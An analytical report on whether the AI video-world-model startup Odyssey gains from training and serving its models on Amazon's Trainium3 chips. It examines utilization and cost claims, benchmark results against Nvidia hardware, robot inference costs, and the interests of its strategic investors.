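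Most of the work of moving an unusual model to Trainium is therefore in its unusual parts. AWS says video models can run on TorchNeuron without special treatment because they consist largely of standard operations, so the standard parts of Odyssey's models should carry over fairly easily. The attention calculation, which relates each new frame to the earlier ones, may need its own kernels. The software that serves users will probably take work too. AWS supplies ready-made serving software for models on its supported list. For other models, developers have to build the layer that handles users, schedules requests and keeps the history in memory. A company that streams frames live has probably already built its own for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt it.

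Amazon said in December 2025 that Decart, which like Odyssey generates video in real time, ran its models four times faster on Trainium at half the cost of GPUs. Amazon did not name the GPUs, so the comparison means little. Still, the claim suggests that a startup with a product similar to Odyssey's could get its model working on Trainium.

### Performance per dollar

Customers care about useful work per dollar more than about speed. For an accelerator,

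performance per dollar = peak speed × utilization ÷ hourly cost,

where utilization is the share of the peak that goes into useful work. For AI models, engineers usually measure it as model FLOP utilization, or MFU.

Peak speed favours Nvidia and cost favours Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* put Trainium3's 8-bit peak at a little over half that of Blackwell Ultra, the GPU inside a GB300, so 2.5 and 5 petaFLOPs are fair round numbers. SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour of a chip costs a large cloud company $1.05 for Trainium3 and $2.31 for a GB300. At full utilization, a dollar an hour would then buy

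- Trainium3: 2.5 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 2.4 petaFLOPs per second
- GB300: 5 ÷ 2.31 ≈ 2.2 petaFLOPs per second

Amazon's advantage is about 10%, so a modest difference in utilization would remove it. If a model ran at 45% utilization on the GB300 and 40% on Trainium3, Nvidia would be slightly ahead.

Precision matters even more, because Nvidia's recent GPUs keep about half of their 8-bit speed at 16 bits, while Trainium3 keeps only about a quarter. With the same costs and equal utilization, the GB300 would do about 1.7 times as much 16-bit work per dollar as Trainium3. A company that trains in 16 bits would need a large discount or much better utilization to save money by switching to Trainium3.

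This calculation uses Amazon's costs, not its customers'. AWS adds a margin when it rents out either chip, and it can choose a smaller one on Trainium. Porting also costs money. In a hypothetical case, a port that takes $1 million of engineers' time and cuts the computing bill by 20% pays for itself once the company has moved work that would have cost $5 million on Nvidia's chips.

### The October 2026 training trial

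Chen and Patel's team at SemiAnalysis spent a couple of weeks training models on Trainium3 racks with TorchNeuron and TorchTitan, a PyTorch library for training. They ran into a couple of bugs and called the experience great, but judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

They preferred Amazon's profiler to both Nvidia's and AMD's. A profiler shows what each part of the chip is doing at each moment, so people who write kernels can see which engine is waiting and for what. They also reported that Amazon uses up to 80,000 processor cores to test its software automatically, and that other chip companies had resisted paying for stable test machines.

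Trainium was harder for earlier users because PyTorch reached the chip through PyTorch/XLA, which recorded operations and ran them later as a group. Developers had to put markers in their code to control this, and they could not use PyTorch's normal tools for training across many chips. Chen and Patel called the conversion "a massive turnoff" and wrote that researchers had to relearn how to write a training loop. In their view, Trainium had long been good for inference, where a company runs the same model for months, but was less suited to research, where people constantly try new designs and need most of PyTorch to work.

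Anthropic got around much of this by writing its own kernels and inference software, according to Patel and colleagues. Few startups can do that, so Anthropic's success with Trainium2 was weak evidence of how a company of Odyssey's size would fare.

AWS (2025) released TorchNeuron as a private beta in December 2025, and it has since reached public beta. In a notice the same month, AWS (2025) told customers who trained through the old route to migrate, because PyTorch 2.9 would be the last version to support that route. Odyssey had a model running on Trainium3 by June 2026, six months after the private beta began and before the version that SemiAnalysis liked. If Odyssey used the standard tools, it was working with an earlier version of the software than Chen and Patel were.

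### The November 2026 inference test

SemiAnalysis released AgentX, an open-source inference benchmark, in August 2026. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) argued that long sessions with AI agents now dominated model serving, and that tests with short, separate prompts no longer represented it.

*Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) describes AgentX, a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of people using a coding agent. Its first dataset came from 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The test used GLM-5.2/5.3, a language model with 744 billion parameters, at 4-bit precision. It measures how many tokens a system handles per dollar of ownership cost at different speeds per user, with nine in ten users getting at least the stated speed.

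Faster service costs more per token, and a world model has a similar tradeoff between speed and cost. SemiAnalysis measured 17,187 tokens a second from each GB300 chip when each user received 130 tokens a second. At $2.31 an hour per chip, that is about 27 million tokens per dollar. When each user received 177 tokens a second, each chip's output fell to 9,535 tokens a second, or about 15 million per dollar. Serving each user 36% faster therefore raised the cost per token by 80%.

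Amazon submitted its first results on 25 November. Trainium3 did more work per dollar than the GB300 at every speed. Its largest lead was 2.28 times, at about 250 tokens a second per user.

A second figure went around as well. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gave both the 2.28 and a lead of 4%, without saying what the 4% measured. It is probably output per chip. A Trainium3 chip costs 1.05 ÷ 2.31 ≈ 0.45 times as much per hour as a GB300 chip, so multiplying each lead per dollar by 0.45 gives the lead per chip:

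| Speed per user (tokens per second) | Work per dollar, Trainium3 ÷ GB300 | Implied output per chip, Trainium3 ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| about 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| about 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| about 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| about 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

At the best point for Trainium3, this gives the 4% that EconoTimes reported. At the other speeds, Trainium3 was level or up to 10% behind. So almost all of its advantage per dollar came from the chip's lower cost. Still, matching a GPU with about twice its peak speed is a good result for Trainium3.

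If the two chips do about the same work per hour, Trainium3 saves an AWS customer money on this task whenever AWS rents it for clearly less than a GB300 chip. The customer's cost falls by a factor of 2.28 only if AWS passes on the entire difference in its own costs.

The GB300 started responding sooner. At the operating point EconoTimes cited, nine in ten requests got their first token within 1.8 seconds on the GB300 and 4.5 seconds on Trainium3. Chen and colleagues agreed that Amazon had room for improvement there. The delay probably matters less for live video, because a coding agent has to process whatever is new in a very long input before it can answer, whereas a world model receives a single key press and the latest frame. Odyssey needs to know whether Trainium3 can finish a frame every 50 milliseconds without fail, which AgentX doesn't measure.

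The test has other limits as evidence about Odyssey. Amazon supplied the results, and SemiAnalysis labelled them an "official preview" that might change during validation. SemiAnalysis attributed the lead partly to Amazon spreading the model's experts across many chips, which helps only mixture-of-experts models. It is also a little unclear which machine was tested. Faisal described a system of up to 144 chips, but Chen and colleagues called it "PDS", a code name their firm had used a year earlier for the air-cooled, 64-chip version.

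The comparison with the GB300 also leaves out Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. Chen and colleagues wrote that Trainium3 beat every other accelerator "besides Vera Rubin". According to Faisal, Nvidia's own numbers on the same dashboard showed Vera Rubin producing 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3, which would be roughly seven times as many as the GB300.

Estimates of Vera Rubin's lead over the GB300 vary widely. Writing for Nvidia, Koparkar (2026) claimed in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that tokens for coding-agent work cost up to 35 times less on Vera Rubin. Ratios that large usually come from comparing the systems at a speed the older one can barely reach. AWS put Vera Rubin's inference performance at two and a half times the GB300's, which compares speed rather than cost. Even the smaller estimates suggest that Trainium3's lead over Nvidia's best hardware had disappeared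 by the time SemiAnalysis measured it, at least for language models. Vera Rubin was not an option for Odyssey at AWS in June, because AWS began renting out the systems only on 1 December.

### Trainium4 and Trainium3SR

AWS expects the first Trainium4 systems to go into production in the second half of 2027. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that AWS promises ten times Trainium3's computing speed at 4 bits, five times its memory bandwidth, twice its memory and twice its power efficiency. That would give each chip about 25 petaFLOPs per second at 4 bits, 24.5 TB per second of memory bandwidth and 288 GiB of memory. Up to 1,152 chips could work as one system, eight times as many as today, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

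A year earlier the targets had been six times the speed and four times the bandwidth. AWS attributed part of the increase to AI agents, which ran hundreds of circuit experiments in less than a week and made a key training circuit 30% more efficient. The tenfold figure is somewhat flattering, though, because it compares the chips on 4-bit calculations, which Trainium3 runs no faster than 8-bit ones. It doesn't show how much a company that trains in 8 or 16 bits would gain. Arithmetic speed will also increase twice as much as memory bandwidth, so a model will have to do about 1,000 FLOPs for each byte it loads to keep the chip busy.

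AWS also announced Trainium3SR, a version for generating tokens very quickly. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes it as a low-latency chip built around SRAM, fast memory that ordinary chips carry only in small amounts. Amazon's own language model, Ergo, produces more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 and 2,200 on Trainium3SR. A live world model needs low latency, but AWS aimed the chip at AI agents, and a model that generates a whole frame at once may gain much less from it.

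Odyssey could probably reuse much of its Neuron code on Trainium4, though its engineers would have to retune kernels for the new balance between arithmetic and memory. Odyssey may also become less dependent on AWS to run that code, since Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027.

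## Odyssey's reported efficiency on Trainium3 and what it shows

In June 2026, Amazon said that Odyssey had reached 80% model FLOP utilization (MFU) on Trainium3, in an industry that considers 40% to 50% well optimized. According to 송, Odyssey and AWS reported at AWS's re:Invent conference in December that the training of Odyssey-3 had reached more than 85% utilization in its most compute-heavy part, with a 3.5-fold improvement in performance per dollar.

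These numbers are impressive for a company with 55 staff, but they are weaker evidence that Trainium3 saved Odyssey money, because the companies did not say which numerical precision they used or what they compared the 3.5 figure with.

### How MFU works

MFU compares the arithmetic that a model needs with the arithmetic its chips could do at full speed:

MFU = FLOPs the model needs per second ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOPs per second of each chip)

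A transformer in training needs roughly six FLOPs per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. Odyssey-3 has 14 billion parameters, so a transformer of its size needs about 84 billion FLOPs per token. Suppose a company trains such a model on 100 chips that can each do 2.5 petaFLOPs per second, or 250 together. If the system gets through 1.5 million tokens a second, then

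84 billion × 1.5 million = 126 petaFLOPs per second, and 126 ÷ 250 ≈ 50%.

At 2.4 million tokens a second, the MFU would be about 81%. The rest is time the chips spend waiting for data from memory or from each other, or doing work that MFU doesn't count. The six-FLOP rule leaves out attention, which adds a lot of computation when the model trains on long videos.

Google researchers introduced the measure in 2022 with PaLM, a language model they trained at 46%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. So 40% to 50% fairly describes what skilled teams get in large training runs. Amazon also called that range the "industry average" in the summary of its article, but the actual average is probably lower.

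A chip can have a higher MFU than another and still be slower. A chip with a peak of 500 trillion FLOPs per second and an MFU of 80% does less work per second than one with a peak of 1,000 trillion and an MFU of 45%. A chipmaker that states its peak cautiously will also get a higher MFU than one that states a peak its chips can hardly ever reach.

### From utilization to cost

Amazon concluded that Odyssey gets "nearly twice the useful compute per dollar compared to typical infrastructure". The arithmetic behind this is presumably 0.80 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 1.78, taking the middle of the 40–50% range. But that is a ratio of utilization, and it equals the cost advantage only if a dollar buys the same peak speed on both chips. If a dollar buys r times as much peak speed on Trainium3 as on the GPU, then

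Trainium3's advantage = r × 0.80 ÷ 0.45.

The two chips break even at r = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.56. Odyssey could therefore pay much more per unit of peak speed for Trainium3 than for the other chip and still break even.

By SemiAnalysis' cost estimates, r against Nvidia's GB300 is about 1.11 for 8-bit arithmetic and 0.59 for 16-bit arithmetic. The second is barely above break-even. With Trainium3 at 80%, its work per dollar relative to the GB300 would be:

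| GPU's MFU | Equal peak speed per dollar | Both chips at 8 bits | Both chips at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.00 | 2.2 | 1.18 |
| 45% | 1.78 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.8 | 0.94 |

So Amazon's claim is about right if Odyssey trained at 8-bit precision, and mostly wrong if it trained at 16-bit. AWS's actual prices, including any discount for Odyssey, could change every number in the last two columns.

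Amazon did not state the numerical precision. It usually advertises the chip by its 8-bit speed, as in *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025). On a 144-chip system, 80% of peak is 290 petaFLOPs per second at 8-bit precision and 77 at 16-bit.

The 80% figure seems more likely to refer to the 16-bit peak. That peak is much easier to approach, because the chip needs to do about 137 FLOPs for each byte it loads from memory, compared with 514 at 8 bits. Most developers outside the largest labs also still train in 16 bits. And when Trainium3 launched, AWS estimated that hand-written code would reach about 60% of the 16-bit peak on ordinary language models, so 80% at 8 bits would be very surprising for a new customer. This evidence isn't conclusive, but on these estimates Odyssey may well have done something difficult that didn't save it much.

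Amazon's comparison also mixes the effect of the chip with that of the model. It compares Odyssey's world model on Trainium3 with other companies' models on other hardware, and some models are easier to run efficiently. The useful comparison would be with Odyssey's own MFU on Nvidia GPUs. Cameron wrote in April that Odyssey had used a "highly optimized orchestration pipeline" to get the most out of its B200s, but gave no percentage. If the same kind of model reached 65% on a GPU, Trainium3's advantage in utilization would shrink from 1.78 times to 1.23 times. At 16 bits and the GB300's cost, Trainium3 would then do about a quarter less work per dollar.

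### What the 80% might leave out

Amazon did not name the model or give the number of chips or the length of the run, all of which can affect MFU. A handful of chips spend less time exchanging data than thousands do, and engineers often measure MFU during a smooth stretch of training. If a system trains at 80% MFU but loses a tenth of its time to failures, restarts and saving its progress, its MFU over the whole run is 72%.

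The definition can matter even more. Amazon described MFU as how much of a chip's theoretical peak a real workload achieves. That description also fits a more lenient measure, hardware FLOP utilization, which counts everything the chip calculates, whether or not the model needs it. The gap between the two comes mainly from recomputation. To save memory, engineers often throw away intermediate results during the prediction step and calculate them again when they are needed. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the work from six FLOPs per parameter and token to eight, so a hardware utilization of 80% would be an MFU of

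0.80 × 6 ÷ 8 = 60%.

Counting attention FLOPs can create a similar discrepancy. A causal world model never compares a frame with later ones, so it needs only about half of the full grid of comparisons between tokens, but some engineers count the full grid. With a few seconds of video, that grid can take as many FLOPs as the rest of a model of this size. The engineers would then count two units of work where the model needs one and a half, and a true MFU of 60% would appear as 80%.

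Amazon may have used the strict definition throughout. But a 60% MFU would already be excellent compared with published training runs, so the headline figure could be too high without the result being wrong.

Diamant also said that Trainium can hold 80% utilization without overheating and that many competing chips cannot. This matters for long training runs because accelerators lower their clock speed when they get too hot or draw too much power, so a rate measured over a few minutes can be hard to sustain for weeks. Amazon attributes Trainium's stability to work on its software, cooling and power delivery. The claim is plausible, but Amazon published no temperatures or clock speeds to support it and did not name the competing chips.

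In the June account, Diamant said Odyssey's engineers needed very little support: "They just went ahead and did it." If so, a small company could get a demanding model running well on Trainium3 before Amazon's new PyTorch software was mature. That counts against the old view that only a customer like Anthropic, with its own team of kernel writers, could use the chip properly.

Amazon used the same episode to argue that startups can get high performance on Trainium "without extensive custom optimization". That claim is harder to accept, because Diamant also called Odyssey's team "very, very impressive" for its ability to optimize. An unusually good team may have done extensive custom work without asking for help, in which case its success is weaker evidence of what an average startup could do.

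### Odyssey-3 and the December figures

Odyssey-3 learned mainly from video instead of from recordings of particular tasks. According to 송, the training data came from internet video, licensed footage from workers wearing cameras, and physics simulations. Odyssey then adapts the model to a machine with a few examples that show the machine's camera angles and how it can move. Popa reported that the model drove a car on roads in India after about 20 hours of driving data and learned to control robot arms from tens of hours of demonstrations. Odyssey said the Pro version had the highest reported score, 66.1, on one test of Physics-IQ Verified, in which models continue videos of real physics experiments. The score counts only the best of eight attempts at each task, so it overstates what a user would get from a single try.

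A finished model is better evidence about Trainium3 than a utilization figure. Odyssey completed a real training project on the chip and released a model that outside companies, including robot makers, then licensed. It is still unclear whether Odyssey did all of the training on Trainium3. It trained its previous model, Odyssey-2 Max, in three stages (general video, then response to actions, then stability over long sessions), and such stages could run on different hardware.

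AWS (2026) listed Cameron and Diamant among the speakers at its infrastructure keynote on 3 December. The re:Invent figures are therefore a joint statement by AWS and its customer Odyssey. AWS's parent company, Amazon, owns shares in Odyssey, and both AWS and Odyssey gain if the figures persuade other companies.

The 85% is not necessarily an improvement on June's 80%, because it covers only the most compute-heavy part of the work. Suppose this part contains 90% of the FLOPs and runs at 85%, while the rest runs at 30%. The overall rate is then

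1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 0.85 + 0.1 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 72%.

The slow tenth of the work takes almost a quarter of the time. It is also not certain what the companies measured. 송's word, *gadongnyul*, means "operating rate", which could mean MFU or the share of time the chip was busy.

The 3.5 is the more important number, since performance per dollar is what a customer cares about. It would cut the cost of a given amount of training by 71%. At Trainium3's launch, Amazon claimed savings of up to 50% for named customers, so Odyssey's result is either exceptional or a different kind of comparison. 송 gives no baseline. The candidates have very different implications (the calculations treat 85% as the overall rate, which is generous):

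- **Odyssey's earlier code on Trainium3.** The price of the chip would be the same before and after, so utilization would have to rise from about 24% to 85%. That is believable for a first port followed by months of tuning. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training could also account for it, because Trainium3's peak is 3.75 times as high at 8 bits. In either case the 3.5 would show how much Odyssey and AWS improved the code, and nothing about Nvidia.
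- **The Nvidia GPUs Odyssey used before, at the same precision.** With the GB300's cost as a rough stand-in for the B200's, the GPUs would have to have run at only 27% in 8 bits, or 14% in 16 bits. This doesn't fit well with Cameron's description of a highly optimized system. A large discount from AWS would make it easier to believe, but other customers could not count on the same discount.
- **16-bit training on Nvidia against 8-bit training on Trainium3.** Here the GPUs could have run at 54%, a perfectly good rate, and the 3.5 would still hold. Much of the gain would come from the change of precision, though, and Nvidia's GPUs run faster at 8 bits too.

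The baseline could also be an older chip, such as the H100 or Trainium2, in which case some of the gain would be ordinary progress between generations. 송 wrote that the companies "improved" performance per dollar, which fits the first reading best, but one verb in a summary of a talk is weak evidence. Until Odyssey or AWS names the baseline, the 3.5 figure can't support a claim that Trainium3 is cheaper than Nvidia's chips.

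### Why a world model might suit Trainium

There are good technical reasons to expect high utilization from Odyssey's models, even if the exact figures are doubtful. The reason that gets the least attention is their small size. Cameron said that Odyssey-3, at 14 billion parameters, is large for a world model but tiny next to the best language models, which have trillions. A common training setup stores about 16 bytes per parameter, including the running averages that guide the updates. For Odyssey-3, that is 224 GB, which fits in the memory of two Trainium3 chips. A model with a trillion parameters would need more than 100 chips just to store the same data for each parameter, and those chips would have to exchange data constantly.

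The computation in a diffusion model such as Odyssey-2 Max is also more predictable than in a mixture-of-experts language model. Each pass multiplies large matrices whose shapes can stay fixed, which suits both Trainium3's multiplier arrays and its compiler.

Long videos, by contrast, make a high MFU harder to reach, because engineers have to spread each sequence over more chips or recalculate intermediate results. The chips have to keep these results for the whole sequence, and they can take up far more memory than the parameters do. Cameron wrote that Odyssey-2 Max could train on sequences up to 20 times longer than in earlier work, because many events become predictable only over a longer stretch of time.

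Odyssey's advantage from small models may not last either, because the company expects to make its models considerably larger. Its co-founder Jeff Hawke said that going from one billion to 15 billion parameters improved benchmark scores, according to Air Street Press' *From driving the world to dreaming it*, which gives Odyssey a reason to keep increasing model size. A world model with hundreds of billions of parameters would face many of the same communication problems as a language model, and the 80% figure from June is little evidence of how Trainium3 would handle one.

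### Do world models need longer training runs?

Amazon said Trainium suits world models because they need unbroken training runs, whereas language models are trained "in bursts".

Nothing in the way a world model learns requires an unbroken run. Like a language model, it learns through a long series of small updates to its parameters. Engineers regularly save the parameters and everything else needed to continue, and can stop and restart from the last saved copy. The length of a run depends on the total work and the hardware:

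time = total FLOPs ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × MFU).

A startup with a few hundred chips may take longer to train a model than a richer company would, but that is because of its budget, and the same would be true if it were training a language model.

Language model training is also a poor example of training in bursts. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours. Most were unplanned, and Meta's engineers worked hard to recover from them quickly because they wanted the run to be as continuous as possible.

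Odyssey's own history supports the same conclusion. When it rented GPUs from Crusoe, it valued being able to add capacity for short bursts, the pattern Amazon attributed to language models. AWS also doesn't seem to treat long runs as a special need of world models when it designs chips. 智东西 reported from re:Invent that AWS is building spare components into Trainium4 to keep long training runs going. AWS explained the chip's design by citing growth in the computing used for AI pretraining in general, which it put at more than fourfold a year.

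Odyssey's training does stand out for the length of its sequences. Longer sequences make each update require more computation and put more strain on memory, but they don't directly affect how many weeks the training can run without a break. The reasonable case that world models suit Trainium3 therefore rests on the shape of their calculations. If Diamant is right that the chip stays cool under sustained load, developers of language models would benefit just as much.

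### What a robot task costs

Training requires large, occasional outlays, while inference costs continue for as long as customers use the model. In an interview with The Verge published on 5 December, Cameron described a test in which two robot arms had to turn on a lamp. Odyssey's model worked out that the lamp first had to be plugged in. When one arm could not line the plug up with the socket, the other helped turn it. *機器人會自己插電 美新創估1年內進家庭* (羅, 2026) reports that Cameron put the cost at about $0.20 each time. 송, who described the same test, specified that this was the cost of inference.

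In June, Cameron had said that Odyssey's tools cost $2 to $4 per person per hour to run. At that rate, $0.20 buys three to six minutes, a believable length for such a task. The robot model may therefore cost about as much per hour as the interactive video did, but if the arms took only one minute, the rate would be $12 an hour.

Twenty cents of computing is a lot for turning on a lamp. Cameron also predicted that in less than a year some households would have humanoid robots tidying children's rooms and emptying dishwashers. If a dishwasher holds 40 items and each is as hard for the robot as the lamp, emptying it would cost $8. Most plates are easier to handle than a plug, so the real figure should be lower, but it would have to be much lower for a household to run the robot every day. Failed attempts also add to the cost. A robot that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average,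 or $0.40 of computing for each lamp. These figures don't include the price of the robot.

Cameron expects the cost to fall as Odyssey gets better at serving the model. Song says the company plans to make the model capable first, then make it cheap to run and use the savings to train a larger model, which helps train the next small one. Better chips and software will surely make a model of fixed size cheaper to run.

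Odyssey has not kept its models at a fixed size, however, and the hourly cost it reported doubled between May 2025 and June 2026. Cameron also predicts that world models will gain an equivalent of language models' reasoning within six months. If that means trying out several possible futures before the robot moves, each task will need more computation. A robot that does this might also make fewer mistakes, so the cost of a completed task could rise or fall.

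These costs aren't yet evidence about Trainium3, because neither 송 nor 羅 says which chips ran the model in the lamp test, and the last hardware Cameron named for live use was Nvidia's H200 and B200. Odyssey would also have a practical reason to serve its models on Trainium3. AWS says customers can shift the same chips between training and inference as their needs change, so Odyssey could train on capacity its users leave idle.

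### Robots that run from the cloud

Cameron expects robots' models to run mostly in data centres, with the robots connecting to them through a service such as Starlink. He argued that a robot that relies on its own hardware is always at a disadvantage, because a data centre can run a much larger model than a robot can carry. Factories need speed and reliability, but they can use wired networks or Wi-Fi. Robots in homes don't need to move quickly.

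The obvious difficulty is delay. Odyssey's 2025 preview responded in 40 milliseconds under ideal conditions. An arm moving at one metre a second travels 4 centimetres in that time, enough to miss a socket or hit a hand. As Cameron says, slower movement helps. At a tenth of that speed, the arm travels only 4 millimetres. But moving slowly doesn't help if the connection drops while the robot is holding something heavy or standing near a child, so some safety controls would have to run on the robot even if the world model ran elsewhere.

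A developer could instead run a small model on the robot for quick reactions and a large one in the cloud for planning. Cameron is sceptical that world models with freely downloadable weights, running on robots, will become the norm. He may be right, but Odyssey sells licences to its own model and would lose business if customers could download a good one for free.

The outcome matters to Amazon because Trainium chips sit in data centres. If robots carry their own models, Odyssey could still train on Trainium3, but most of the inference would run on other companies' chips inside the robots. If the models stay in the cloud, each working robot would create steady demand for data-centre computing. At the $2 to $4 an hour that Cameron quoted in June, 10,000 robots working eight hours a day would need $58 million to $117 million of computing a year. The lower figure is about a fifth of what Odyssey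 raised in its Series B. At that scale, a modest difference in cost between Trainium3 and a GPU would be worth many millions of dollars a year to Odyssey.

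## Investors that also sell chips or computing to Odyssey

Amazon, AMD, Nvidia and Google all sell or rent out AI chips, and all four have invested in Odyssey, directly or through venture arms. Only Amazon has an announced agreement to supply the company. Odyssey may have chosen Trainium partly for the investment and support that came with it, which makes its use of the chip harder to interpret.

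### Strategic and financial investors

A purely financial investor buys shares to sell them later at a higher price. Odyssey's include Natural Capital, which led the June 2026 round, and Air Street, which made the first investment in the company. Such investors gain from the choice of chip only if it makes Odyssey more valuable.

A strategic investor also wants its shares to rise, but it has another business reason to invest, such as winning a customer. Its interests can therefore conflict with those of the other shareholders. Suppose, with invented figures, that Amazon owns 4% of Odyssey, that Odyssey pays AWS $50 million a year, and that AWS keeps 35% of this as profit. Another supplier then offers the same computing for $40 million. Natural Capital would want Odyssey to switch. Amazon's share of the $10 million saving would be $400,000 a year, but it would lose $17.5 million a year in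 profit from AWS. The smaller a supplier's stake, the more its interests as a supplier outweigh its interests as an owner.

In-Q-Tel invests in companies whose technology US intelligence agencies could use, so its business interest in Odyssey is closer to a buyer's than a seller's.

### What the four companies sell and could gain

Amazon can earn money from Odyssey whichever chip Odyssey uses, because AWS rents out both Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. Haranas reported that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in December that AWS had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add 2 million more over two years. But the price Amazon pays for those GPUs includes Nvidia's profit margin. Amazon designs Trainium itself, so it presumably keeps more of each dollar customers spend on that chip.

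Amazon could also learn from Odyssey. Diamant told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that Odyssey's input would help with Trainium's development. In the June release, he spoke only of optimizing Odyssey's models for the chip. Designers settle a chip's features years before customers use it, so it helps to know early what world models need. If these models become a large market, that knowledge could be worth more to Amazon than anything Odyssey pays AWS.

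Amazon could also profit from its shares in Odyssey. It has not disclosed how much of the $310 million it invested, but $60 million, for example, would have bought about 4.1% of the company. If Odyssey reached Runway's $5.3 billion valuation without issuing more shares, that stake would be worth $219 million.

AMD makes GPUs that compete with Nvidia's chips and Trainium. AMD says its venture arm has more than 70 active portfolio companies and has invested over $2 billion in AI. If the two figures cover the same companies, the average investment is a little under $30 million per company, which would have bought about 2% of Odyssey. Odyssey has not said that it uses AMD's chips, so AMD may have invested in the hope of winning it as a customer later.

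AMD's relationship with World Labs, one of Odyssey's competitors, grew from an investment into a planned acquisition. After AMD's early investment, the two companies worked together on technology and sales, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*. In September 2026, AMD announced plans to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock, as reported in *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* (Shao, 2026). If the purchase goes through, AMD will be a shareholder in Odyssey and the owner of a direct competitor.

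Nvidia already has competing products. Besides GPUs, it offers Cosmos world models, Isaac software for simulating robots, and Jetson computers that run AI on robots. Nvidia says its venture arm, NVentures, gives startups technical help and sales support and helps them build Nvidia's technology into their products. Nvidia also has a separate corporate investment arm. Nvidia's *How NVIDIA Fuels the AI Revolution With Investments in Game Changers and Market Makers* describes that arm's purpose as strategic collaborations that improve Nvidia's platform and expand the group of companies around it.

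Nvidia depends less than Amazon on winning any particular developer, because it can profit from growth in world models generally. In October 2026 NVentures invested in the startup Reactor. Reactor's software makes world models cheaper and faster to run, and the company also sells a cloud service for them. Shao reported that Reactor would spend part of the investment on computing capacity. If Reactor succeeds, more companies will be able to afford world models, and many will probably run them on Nvidia's chips.

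GV is the hardest of the four to classify, but in this deal it looks mostly like a financial investor. Its money comes from Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google rents out its own AI chips, and its research lab DeepMind makes a world model, Genie, which The Next Web said the self-driving company Waymo was already using. A strategic investor with these interests might have pushed Odyssey towards Google's cloud, but GV joined a round in which Odyssey named AWS, Google's largest cloud competitor, as its preferred provider. Luna Schmid, a GV partner, told the Financial Times that heavy spending on computing would help world models reach their "GPT-3" moment, an argument about growth that any financial investor could have made.

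Having competitors as shareholders carries some risk. Investors in private companies often receive financial reports, and larger ones may get a board seat. Odyssey has not said what its strategic investors are allowed to see. A shareholder that builds its own world models could learn a good deal from Odyssey's computing bills and launch plans, even without seeing any code.

### Whether Nvidia joined the June round

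Nvidia had invested by February 2026, when Cameron announced the money from NVentures. The Next Web called that investment part of the Series A, but EQT Ventures had led the Series A 15 months earlier, and Cameron did not describe the new money as part of any lettered round. It is unclear whether Nvidia bought more shares in June.

The Financial Times reported that Nvidia invested in Odyssey. The Decoder also named Nvidia but credited the Financial Times, so its article isn't independent evidence. Reuters and Air Street Press did not name Nvidia, and neither did Odyssey in its release of 17 June. The release's list of investors ended with "and others", so Nvidia could be one of them, though a startup would usually want to name such a famous investor.

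The Financial Times may have mixed existing shareholders with new ones. It counted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and the investor Elad Gil among the participants, while Odyssey described both as existing investors. The newspaper could easily have done the same with Nvidia.

Odyssey's own website provides better evidence that Nvidia at least planned to take part. *Our $325M Fundraise to Accelerate World Simulation* (Cameron, 2026), a page dated 8 June, announced a $325 million round. It named Nvidia and an investor called Axiom as participants and listed the existing investors separately. Nine days later, the total was $310 million, and Nvidia and Axiom were no longer named.

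The change looks deliberate. In August the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised AMD on the deal, described the round in nearly the same words as the 8 June page. The firm mentioned researchers from the same five AI labs, a detail missing from Odyssey's release, but gave the lower total and left out Nvidia and Axiom. It probably copied a corrected version of Odyssey's text.

There are several possible explanations:

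- Nvidia and Axiom withdrew, or did not complete their investments in time, and the round shrank by their combined $15 million.
- Odyssey first counted Nvidia's February money as part of the Series B and later took it out. In that case, one would also expect to find Samsung Next, which invested at the same time, on the 8 June list.
- Nvidia did invest in June, but one of the companies didn't want to publicise it in an announcement that promoted Amazon's chips. This accounts for the missing name but not for the missing $15 million.

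Nvidia was probably not part of the final $310 million, because its name and some of the money disappeared at the same time. However, the Financial Times gave the final total and still included Nvidia, which is a real reason for doubt. Neither Nvidia nor Odyssey appears to have explained the discrepancy. Even if Nvidia did not invest in June, it presumably kept the shares it already had.

### The argument that Odyssey voted against Nvidia

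The Next Web wrote that the round could "read like a vote against the market leader". That interpretation is right only if Nvidia's absence was Odyssey's decision, the new investors are taking Nvidia's place, and Odyssey is replacing Nvidia's chips with Amazon's because it prefers them.

If Nvidia did not invest, that is weak evidence of what Odyssey wanted. A venture arm may skip a round because the price has gone up, because it prefers smaller companies, or because other investors have taken all the shares on offer. Nvidia may also have lost interest once Amazon became the preferred provider, but that would have been Nvidia's decision rather than Odyssey's.

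Amazon and AMD compete with Nvidia, but Nvidia was willing to share a startup with a competitor's venture arm. GV was already a shareholder when Nvidia invested in February. AMD doesn't avoid companies that Nvidia backs, either. In April, the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) named both AMD and Nvidia among the investors in World Labs' $1 billion round.

AMD's investment weakens the argument somewhat. Committing to Trainium would have shut out AMD as well as Nvidia, so AMD had more reason to invest if Odyssey was still open to other suppliers.

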